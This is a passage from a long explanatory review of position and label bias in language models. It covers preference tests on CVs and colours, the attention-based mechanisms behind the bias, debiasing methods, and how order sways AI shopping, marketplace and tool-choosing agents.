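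| Has a fragile preference for a | about 50% | above 50% |
| Is indifferent | about 50% | 50% |

At temperature zero, a model that always follows position picks each option half the time across both orders, whether it is indifferent or has a fragile preference. At temperature one, random variation sometimes outweighs the position bonus, more often in favour of the option the model prefers.

In their toy example, a is worth 5, b is worth 5.1, and the first option gets a bonus of 0.2, so the first option always wins at temperature zero. We can then add a random number between −0.4 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, to the first option's score.

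1. If a comes first, it scores 5.2 plus the random number, and b scores 5.1. Option a wins if the random number is above −0.1. That covers 0.5 of a range of length 0.8, so a wins 62.5% of the time.
2. If b comes first, it scores 5.3 plus the random number, and a scores 5. Option b wins if the random number is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time.
3. Over both orders, b wins 37.5% of the time when it is second and 87.5% when it is first, an average of 62.5%.

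If both options were worth 5, the first option would win 75% of the time in either order, and each option would win half the time overall. The average share for the first position is 75% in both examples, so you can see the preference for b only by comparing the two orders.

The test can miss a preference if the random variation is too small. With random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, the first option would still win every time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was indifferent.

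### What the CV and colour experiments found

Yin and colleagues applied the test to CVs and to paint colours for a child's room. Colours are useful because, unlike CVs, they carry no personal names, genders or work histories. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all small models from 2024 that are now badly out of date. For each model, Yin and colleagues chose one pair of colours from each of four quality tiers such that neither colour consistently won.

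At temperature zero, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. At temperature one, with 600 comparisons per pair, the models showed a statistically significant lean towards one colour in eight of the 12 cases. Most of these leans were slight. For example, GPT-4o-mini chose Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow 56% of the time. The largest lean was Llama's, which chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time.

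Five of the 12 CV pairs showed a significant lean, the largest when Llama chose one of two mediocre CVs 66% of the time. In four of the other seven, the model chose by position in at least 99% of comparisons at that quality level, even at temperature one. Each CV in those four pairs was bound to win about half the time, whatever the model would have chosen without the effect of order, so the lack of a significant lean doesn't show that the model was indifferent.

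These experiments show that these models have some fragile preferences. They can't show how common such preferences are, because the experiments excluded any pair that a model judged consistently.

The favoured position also changed with quality. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each model chose the first option at temperature one. It includes Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model from 2025 that was tested for position bias only on colours.

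| Model and task | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, CVs | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, CVs | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CVs | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

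All four models preferred the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, though they switched at different levels of quality. The CV results are more convincing here because they cover four professions, while each colour result comes from a single pair.

With three options, the models didn't always switch to the last one as quality fell. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle third-tier CV 92% of the time, and at temperature zero it always chose the middle colour in that tier. When given three second-tier colours at temperature zero, Llama chose the first and last equally often and never chose the middle one.

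### Is a slight lean a preference?

At temperature one, the program draws from the model's probabilities unchanged, so the 600 comparisons estimate each option's average probability over the two orders. Raising the temperature doesn't uncover a hidden opinion, since a developer who can see those probabilities could calculate the same average from two prompts, one for each order.

A small difference in that average may not be a preference. A lean of about 54% was significant with 600 comparisons, but 51% would be enough with 10,000, so the line between fragile preference and indifference depends partly on how many comparisons the tester runs. The colour experiment also used only one wording of the question, and its options were words. A model might lean towards "Gentle Coral" because that phrase is likely to follow that question, and a different wording might reverse the lean.

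Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices between two options aren't enough to determine how often a judge has no preference. If a judge picks option A 60% of the time, it might favour A in 60% of cases and B in the rest. Or it might favour A in 20% of cases and have no preference in the other 80%, where it picks each option half the time.

But a slight lean can also understate a preference. Zhang and colleagues model position as a shift in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities. Suppose a judge would choose a over b 75% of the time if position had no effect, and would choose the first of two equal options 98% of the time. It will then choose a 99.3% of the time when a comes first and 5.8% of the time when b does. Averaged over both orders, it chooses a 52.5% of the time, so a tester could easily miss the preference.

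GPT-4o-mini chose whichever of the two colours above came first 89% of the time. Correcting for this with the same formula raises its lean from 56% to about 66%. This is a rough estimate that assumes position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in either order.

It is therefore fair to say a model has a "preference" if that means only that its choices lean one way once order is balanced. The experiments show that a strong position effect can hide a difference in the model's probabilities. They don't show that a preference would survive rewording, or that many preferences would together form a consistent utility function.

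Tests where the difference between options is known in advance give stronger evidence that order can override something important. In Roy and colleagues' CV test, two of the four models picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. In some of those failures the models declared a tie, but they did better when the same pairs were reversed, so the CVs contained information they could use to tell the candidates apart.

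### Order compared with gender

Yin and colleagues also compared CVs with male and female names. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time at temperature zero, but order had a much larger effect. At temperature one, the model chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of mixed-gender comparisons, almost as often as in same-gender comparisons (93.6%). For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 84.3% and 87.6%. The paper gives two conflicting mixed-gender figures for Llama, 72.3% and 86.5%, but order outweighed gender in both.

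The one exception was Claude 3 Haiku's choices among the best CVs, where it chose the first candidate only 55% of the time and the woman 71% of the time.

A strong position bias can make a model look fair. In the weakest tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the second candidate every time, so men and women each won half of the comparisons. In the second tier, where position decided fewer of the choices, women won 67%. Women listed first won 40.6% of the time in that tier, compared with 6.2% for men listed first. An audit that measured only how often each gender won would have found no gender bias in the weakest tier and a large one in the second, though the model may have had the same preference for women in both.

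Names also affected the choices. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the two names appeared equally often with each CV.

### Does reasoning help when no answer is correct?

Reasoning can make a model less dependent on order if it leads to the same answer whichever option comes first, as it can with a maths problem. The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker for choices such as picking between two good stories, where there may be no such answer.

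Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that its consistency improved only slightly. Xu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On one set of stories, their measure of its position bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. Asking their judges to check the rubric step by step reduced the average strength of the bias by about 8%. GPT-5.4 had its 66% flip rate at high effort, so high effort evidently doesn't guarantee consistency.

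Earlier studies of reasoning judges and of small models' economic choices also found that reasoning reduced the bias less, or even increased it, when no answer was correct. The increase may not extend to large models, but it means extra reasoning can't be treated as a safe default.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Feng and colleagues had judges write down their criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, though most of it remained. They infer that judges otherwise change their standards depending on which answers they see, a tendency they call situational preference. Fixed criteria give the judge the same standard to apply when the order of the answers is swapped.

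Having several copies of a model debate the verdict worked less well. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, debate raised the share of easy pairs judged inconsistently from 12.9% to 33.4%. With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate also raised inconsistency on easy pairs, but it lowered inconsistency on hard pairs from 64.9% to 51.8%.

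## Why do language models favour some positions and labels?

The position bonus in Yin and colleagues' toy example describes a model's behaviour without explaining its cause. Most language models are transformers, and only two parts of a transformer's calculation depend on the order of the text. Causal attention limits each token to information from earlier tokens, and position encodings represent how far apart tokens are. Experiments also show that some models favour particular option letters, wherever those letters appear. Explanations for why a given model favours the first option over the last, or A over C, are still mostly conjecture.

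### Causal attention

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens and gives more weight to those that match the current token well. Chatbots generally use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because they write from left to right.

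If a prompt contains two CVs, the model can use information from the first when it processes the second, but not the reverse. The final token of the prompt, where the answer begins, can draw on both.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, showed how much this can matter. They gave 21 small models reading-comprehension questions with four options. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Ok and Lee tested three explanations for the gap of 14.7 points:

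- **Unfamiliar format.** Models may rarely see the passage last in training. But the gap was about the same with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and five solved examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.
- **Forgetting.** A long passage might make the model lose track of the options. But the models could repeat the options slightly more accurately when the passage came last.
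- **Causal attention.** If the passage comes last, the options can't draw on it. The models did about as well with no passage at all as they did with the passage last.

Models that let tokens draw on text both before and after them had much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 models and near zero for Dream, a diffusion language model. It was also near zero for BERT and similar older models, but that result is weaker evidence because those models seem to have been close to guessing.

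When Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Copying in the options' internal numbers from a passage-first prompt raised it by 6.0 points. Step-by-step reasoning halved the gap between the two orders, since the new tokens can draw on both the passage and the options. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is 12 points below the passage-last result, so the blocking must also have harmed accuracy in some other way.

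Together, these tests are strong evidence that causal attention is the main cause of this gap. They don't directly explain why a model favours the first of two CVs, because Ok and Lee moved the passage and not the options. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was A and 9.9 when it was D, which Ok and Lee attribute to D being closest to the passage. Causal attention alone can't explain that difference, because no option can draw on a passage that comes after it.

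### How early tokens gain influence

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how causal attention can favour the beginning of a text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each draws equally on itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. In the next layer, it draws equally on the three updated tokens, but the second is now half made up of the first, so the first token's share of the mixture grows. The table shows what the third token consists of after each layer.

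| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This doesn't happen in real models, partly because they have residual connections, which the proof leaves out. These connections carry each token's own numbers forward and add the result of attention to them.

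Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add these connections back. Suppose each token in the example keeps half of its own numbers and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, 32% of the third token comes from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from the third itself. The middle token now has the least influence, as in the "lost in the middle" effect.

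Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the real proportions in each layer of several models and compared each token's predicted influence with its measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch was 0.09 on their scale, versus 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections.

This is good evidence about which tokens influence the output, but more influence doesn't always make an option more likely to be chosen. If the first CV has more influence, its faults may count for more as well as its strengths. That would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that models chose the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, but none of these studies tested the connection.

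### Position encodings

Apart from the causal restriction, attention ignores the order of the tokens it draws on, so position encodings add it. The most common kind, RoPE, rotates each token's numbers by an angle proportional to its place in the text, so the match between two tokens depends on their distance apart. The match tends to weaken with distance, which favours nearby tokens. Another kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the match for each token of distance.

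Position encodings therefore tend to favour the end of a prompt, while causal attention favours the beginning. Wu and colleagues calculate where the two effects balance. If a token's weight halves with each step back, the most influential token is about 10 tokens back after 10 layers and about 20 tokens back after 20 layers. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same opposition in Llama-3-8B. When the model was given 20 documents, causal attention generally favoured those furthest from the answer, and RoPE favoured the nearest.

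The two causes overlap, because a model can also get position information from the causal restriction. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identified internal numbers that change steadily with a token's position, and found that altering the restriction in early layers changed attention in later layers.

### Taking order out of the calculation

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, changes both causal attention and position encodings in an existing model, without retraining it. For a prompt with several options, it works as follows:

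1. It lets every option draw on every other option. Within an option, tokens still draw only on earlier ones, so the words keep their order.
2. It measures how well the options match each other, leaving out the position encodings.
3. It assigns new positions. When it processes an option, it treats that option as the last in the list and places the best-matching of the others closest to it.
4. It does the same for the text after the options, and repeats the process in every layer.

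With two CVs, the model processes each as if it came second. No step uses the original order of the options, so swapping them can't change the answer, except through rounding error.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on judge models that had to pick the better of two responses. The table shows their accuracy on reasoning problems, with the average of the two fixed orders added.

| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Average of both | Random order, as reported | PINE |
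|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

The paper compares PINE with the random order and reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But a random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for three of these judges the reported random-order score is lower than both. If we compare PINE with that average instead, the gain for Llama-3-70B shrinks from 8.7 points to about 3.5, the gain for Llama-3-8B almost disappears, and Qwen1.5-72B does about 7 points worse with PINE. PINE removes the dependence on order, but its effect on accuracy is less clear.

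PINE raised Llama-3-70B's average accuracy on questions about retrieved documents by 1.2 points with 10 documents but lowered it by 2.0 points with 20. Comparing two responses took about twice as long with PINE as without it, and answering questions with 20 documents took about eight times as long, though Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code. PINE also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial services don't have.

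A simpler approach gives all the options the same position and blocks attention between them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the full set of comparisons from 64.8% to 61.7%, while PINE raised it to 66.7%. *Set-LLM* (2025) also changes attention and position encodings, and proves that the model then gives the same output for any order of the options.

### A model that doesn't generate text

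Keeping the options apart can work well if the model has been trained for it. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, a small decision model that reads a question with all its options and scores each option without writing any text. Each token can draw on the text before and after it, so causal attention can't make the model depend on order. Even so, reordering the options changed its answer to 25.8% of 951 questions.

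Laya's position encodings still indicate where each option appears. To isolate their effect, Khan and L gave the model 12 options with identical descriptions and assigned the option names at random. An unbiased model would give each position a probability of 8.3%, but Laya's probabilities ranged from 4% for the least favoured position to 18% for the most favoured.

They then trained Laya further on 2,818 examples in three ways. In the third, all options start at the same position, and the model reads each one without using information from the others.

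| Version | Answers changed by reordering | Favourite place compared with least favourite, 12 identical options |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 25.8% | 4.9 times |
| Further training, options in fixed order | 11.4% | 1.4 times |
| Further training, options shuffled | 7.2% | 2.2 times |
| Further training, options kept apart | 0.5% | 1.2 times |

Most of the improvement from shuffled training came from the extra training, not the shuffling. When Khan and L repeated the training with different random seeds, the share of changed answers ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. Training with shuffling also left a stronger preference among identical options.

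Keeping the options apart barely lowered accuracy, from 86.3% for the shuffled version to 86.0%. This may not hold for every task, since many of Laya's questions involve sorting short messages into categories, which requires less comparison between options than judging two essays.

### Is it the letter or the place?

The version of Laya that kept its options apart still favoured some option names over others. Changes to attention and position encodings don't remove this kind of bias, because a label is part of the text.

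*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers among the options and found that some models avoided D. Like an ordinary swap test, this method can't separate label bias from position bias, so the result doesn't show whether the models were avoiding the letter or its position.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. For each letter, they measured a model's accuracy when that letter was the correct answer, then took the standard deviation across the letters. Zero means the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on MMLU.

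| Labels | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 66.5% |
| A to D in shuffled order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% |

When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B, for example, could appear anywhere in the list, GPT-3.5's uneven results across letters barely changed. The unevenness should have mostly disappeared if the model had been favouring positions. It did almost disappear when they removed the letters and left only the positions.

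Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models and concluded that label bias is a main cause of the effect and that position bias is irregular. Some models, including Llama-30B, still clearly favoured some positions when the option letters were removed. For Llama-2-70B, removing the letters slightly strengthened this preference on two of three tests.

Removing the letters also meant that GPT-3.5 had to write out the option instead of giving a letter. *ABCD* tested these two changes separately with its nonsense questions, on which guessing scores 25%. Each prompt contained five solved examples, which had the correct answer in the same place as the test question.

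When the options were lettered and the models answered with a letter, several of the 13 models scored above 95% by copying the pattern, and none averaged below 40%. Some still scored highly when dashes replaced the option letters but the models had to answer with a letter. When the options kept their letters but the models had to write out the answer, six models averaged close to 25%. When dashes replaced the letters and the models had to write out the answer, eight averaged close to 25%.

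The way a model had to answer therefore mattered more than the labels it saw. This suggests that part of the effect in Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes from a tendency to write certain letters, rather than a preference for the options next to them. But *ABCD* measured copying from examples, and the models scored about 25% when the answers were placed at random, so it isn't direct evidence of a built-in preference for any letter.

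On real exam questions, using dashes and full-text answers cut the variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer to about a third, on average. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the same change made almost no difference overall.

Researchers still disagree about whether position bias or label bias is stronger. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute and accept Zheng and colleagues' view that label bias dominates. They also cite a study in which 43 models chose A too often even after researchers randomised the order of the options. But if A was always the label of the first option, the models may have been favouring the position rather than the label.

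*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. When models wrote their own multiple-choice questions, they rarely made D the correct answer. Without letters, they put the correct answer first more often, so the letters had been reducing a position bias. However, writing questions is a different task from answering them, and Zheng and colleagues' models date from 2023 or earlier. Label bias is well established in some models, but there is no good basis for calling it the main cause in current ones.

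### Does training data create the bias?

Label bias may arise because some letters are correct more often in the training data. Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters. They speculate that the preference comes from an interaction between the data, model size and training settings.

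Wu and colleagues trained small networks so that they could control the data. Each network received eight labelled items and had to label a new one by finding its match among them. Deeper networks favoured early items even when the match was equally likely to be in any position, so position bias can arise without uneven data.

Uneven training data can still add to position bias. When the match was always first or last in the training data, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while those with only causal attention learned to favour only the beginning. Of the set-ups tested, only networks with position encodings and this kind of training data neglected the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the neglect of the middle to the model's structure, but they measured models already trained on ordinary text, so their results may include biases learned from that text.

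He and colleagues add a third cause, arguing that later training, such as instruction tuning, amplifies biases a model already has. The evidence here doesn't support this as a general rule. Instruction tuning made almost no difference to the gap in Ok and Lee's experiment, and in *RBCorr* (2026) instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly across the labels than the original models did.

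## What does order do when AI agents choose products, suppliers and tools?

An agent acts on its choices, for example by buying a product, accepting a supplier's offer or calling an online service. Agents that buy things for their users were on general sale by late 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that subscribers paying OpenAI $20 a month could use one.

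Order can affect such an agent in two ways. A web page may show it several options at once in some order, as in the tests with CVs. Or offers may reach it one at a time, so it can accept one before seeing the rest, much as a planner can stop at the first route it finds. Both kinds of order have large effects in experiments, but how much they harm the buyer is less clear, because many of the experiments used equally good options.

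### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. It explained its reasoning and then put one product in the basket.

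The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" to estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's choices. In their statistical model, a conditional logit, each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score, and the chance of a purchase is proportional to *e* raised to that score. With Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score. Since *e* to the power 1.224 is about 3.4, the agent would buy a product in the top row 3.4 times as often as an identical one directly below it.

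The table applies the published estimates to a page of eight identical products. A model that ignored position would choose the product in each position 12.5% of the time.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
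| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but the best position was different for each. The top left corner was by far the best position for GPT-4.1 but mediocre for the other two.

When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, its effect hardly shrank. Without that instruction, favouring the top row could be sensible, since real shops often put their most relevant products there. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain text list with no images, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. The favoured position can also change without warning, as it did from the bottom row to the top between the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release.

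In another test, the agents sometimes bought a plainly worse product. One listing had an average rating 0.1 stars higher than the others and was otherwise identical. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a lower-rated listing 28.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 15% of the time. With no other differences between the listings, position and chance are the only obvious explanations. The rating gap was very small, though, and the models made far fewer mistakes when ratings varied more.

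### What is a good position worth?

The same estimates give the value of a position in money. With Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of price subtracted 1.623. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.754, and *e* to the power 0.754 is about 2.1, so a product in the top row could cost about 2.1 times as much and sell as well as it would in the bottom row. The figure is 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

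The advantage looks much smaller in stars. By the same method, the top row was worth about 0.25 stars with Claude Sonnet 4, 0.13 with GPT-4.1 and 0.06 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a product in the bottom row with a noticeably better rating could still win. The doubling of price is also probably an extrapolation, because the researchers made only modest random changes to prices.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such values directly, by raising a product's price until the model gave it up. They mainly studied sales messages, and their method works as follows:

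1. Take two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add a sentence to the description of one, such as "Only a few left in stock."
2. Ask a model which it recommends. Each product comes first in half of the trials and carries the sentence in half of them.
3. Raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26% above the other.
4. Find the smallest increase at which the model chooses that product no more than half the time. This is the sentence's price-equivalent.

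Influences that look similar when prices are equal can have very different price-equivalents. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product described as having few left in stock 95% of the time, but that description had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%. It chose the product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers every time at equal prices, and that description had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on headphones costing $130.

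GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the added sentence had little influence. The two products had different prices in seven out of eight trials, so the model usually had a good reason to prefer one.

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much first place alone is worth by giving models two identical products with no added sentences. At equal prices, every model chose the first one always or nearly always. The table shows how much more the first product could cost before each model chose it only half the time.

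| Model | Price-equivalent of first place |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | over 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 80% |

The smallest price increase was 2%, so a figure below that means only that the true value lies somewhere between zero and 2%.

For the first four models, order was close to a pure tie-breaker. It decided between identical products, but almost any saving outweighed it. Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, however, chose the first product more than half the time even when it cost 80% more than an identical one.

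These results seem to conflict with the finding that the top row was worth a doubling of price, but they come from different models and different kinds of comparison. When two products are identical except for price, price is the only reason to prefer one, so a price-sensitive model picks the cheaper one. The products in the mock shop also differed in brand, features and ratings, so price had less influence and it took a larger price difference to offset position. A model that passes over the first of two identical products for a small discount may therefore still be swayed by position when the products differ.

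Position also changed how well a sales message worked. When the first of two products carried the message "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", GPT-4o favored it at prices up to 7.1% higher than the second's. When the second product carried the same message, GPT-4o chose it no more than half the time, even at equal prices. A claim of over 100,000 customers supported a similar price premium in both positions, 22.8% for the first product and 20.4% for the second. When GPT-4o saw the two products in a screenshot instead of text, its choices depended almost entirely on position.

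Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial decision model that, like Laya, scores the options without writing any text. It chose the first product in 60.1% of trials overall, and in every trial when the products were identical and cost the same.

### The first offer to arrive

When an agent asks several businesses for offers, it has to decide when to stop waiting, which it doesn't have to do when it reads a fixed shop page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might want a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches a directory, messages some of the restaurants, receives offers from their agents and pays for one.

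The order of businesses in the directory made little difference to the stronger models. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third business 57.1% of the time when looking for restaurants and 66.7% when looking for building contractors.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, while later offers often got 0% to 7%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some set-ups. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference.

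This could have harmed customers only if the offers differed. Bansal and colleagues say the three businesses in the directory test were identical, but they don't say whether the competing offers were. If the offers were identical, accepting the first one saved time and left the customer no worse off. The result would then show that agents stop looking once they have an acceptable offer, and that fast businesses win the sales. It would not show that agents pass over a better offer they have already received, or even that they would refuse to wait if they had reason to expect one.

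When offers do differ, accepting the first suitable one is a small mistake at worst under the simulation's scoring, but accepting the first offer without checking it can be a large one. A purchase that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items. Suppose a dish costs $11 on average, so a suitable meal is worth $22. A customer who pays $10 for it gains $12, and one who pays $12 gains $10. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant without the live music they asked for loses $10.

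In another experiment in the same market, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100. The customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. But a longer list also gives agents more text to misread, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so its evidence about order is indirect.

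In another experiment, each agent started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result and did better than picking a suitable business at random. Their results suggest that they compared at least some of the offers, because an agent that always took the first suitable offer should do only about as well as a random pick, unless cheaper businesses also replied faster.

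The bias also makes an agent's purchases hard to interpret, since the agent may have chosen a business only because the business replied quickly. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, counts a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only after the model passes a check for this effect.

### Five tools that do the same job

Agents also choose between tools, such as online services that forecast the weather or translate text. Several companies often offer the same service and charge for each use. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools and, for each group, 100 requests that any of the five could handle. They gave each request five times to each of seven models, rotating the list of tools so that every tool came first once.

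They measured bias by total variation distance, which compares the model's choices with an even split. If P₁ to P₅ are the shares of calls that go to the five places in the list, the position bias is

½ × (|P₁ − 0.2| + |P₂ − 0.2| + |P₃ − 0.2| + |P₄ − 0.2| + |P₅ − 0.2|).

Suppose a model chooses among five tools, calling the one listed first 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An even split would give each 20%, so the first share is 0.4 too high and the other four are each 0.1 too low. These differences add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to go to a different position to make the split even. The measure is zero for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always calls the tool in the same position. Applying the same formula to each tool's share of calls, regardless of its position, gives the tool bias.

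| Model | Position bias | Tool bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |

If DeepSeek's bias all favoured one place, a value of 0.504 would mean that it called the tool there about 70% of the time.

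These averages combine groups of tools that gave different results. In some groups, such as services that find the coordinates of an address, all the models strongly favoured one tool. In others, no tool stood out, and the models relied more on position. A few groups showed both biases.

Part of this pattern is a mathematical necessity, because every tool appears equally often in every position, so a model that always calls the same tool can't show a position bias. But a model with no favourite tool could have chosen at random and shown neither bias. These models favoured certain positions instead, which fits the idea of a position bonus.

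*Advertising to Agents* (2026) also reports a smaller, exploratory test with identical tool listings, in which the first tool's share of calls was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. If the agent always called one of two tools, that would be a split of 86% to 14%. Claude, however, called the second tool more often.

When the tools are equivalent, choosing by position doesn't hurt the user, only the companies whose tools the agents rarely call. But two tools that can both answer a request may differ in speed or reliability, and a model that chooses by position will sometimes keep calling the worse one. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest removing the unsuitable tools and choosing among the rest at random.

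### Do people depend on position more than AI agents do?

None of these experiments had people make the same choices. The closest comparison is a study of music recommendations, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which asked 13 models to choose four songs to preview from a list of 48 titles. Each model played 1,440 agents with different ages, countries and favourite genres, and each agent saw the titles in a new random order.

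Most of the models chose songs from all 48 positions about equally often. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred songs near the top. People showed a much stronger preference for top songs in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts that also used 48 unfamiliar songs. Hashemi and colleagues think the difference arises because people find it hard to consider 48 songs, whereas a model processes the whole list.

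They treat the comparison as qualitative because the tasks differed. The people listened to recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. An even spread of choices across list positions could also hide opposite biases that cancel out.

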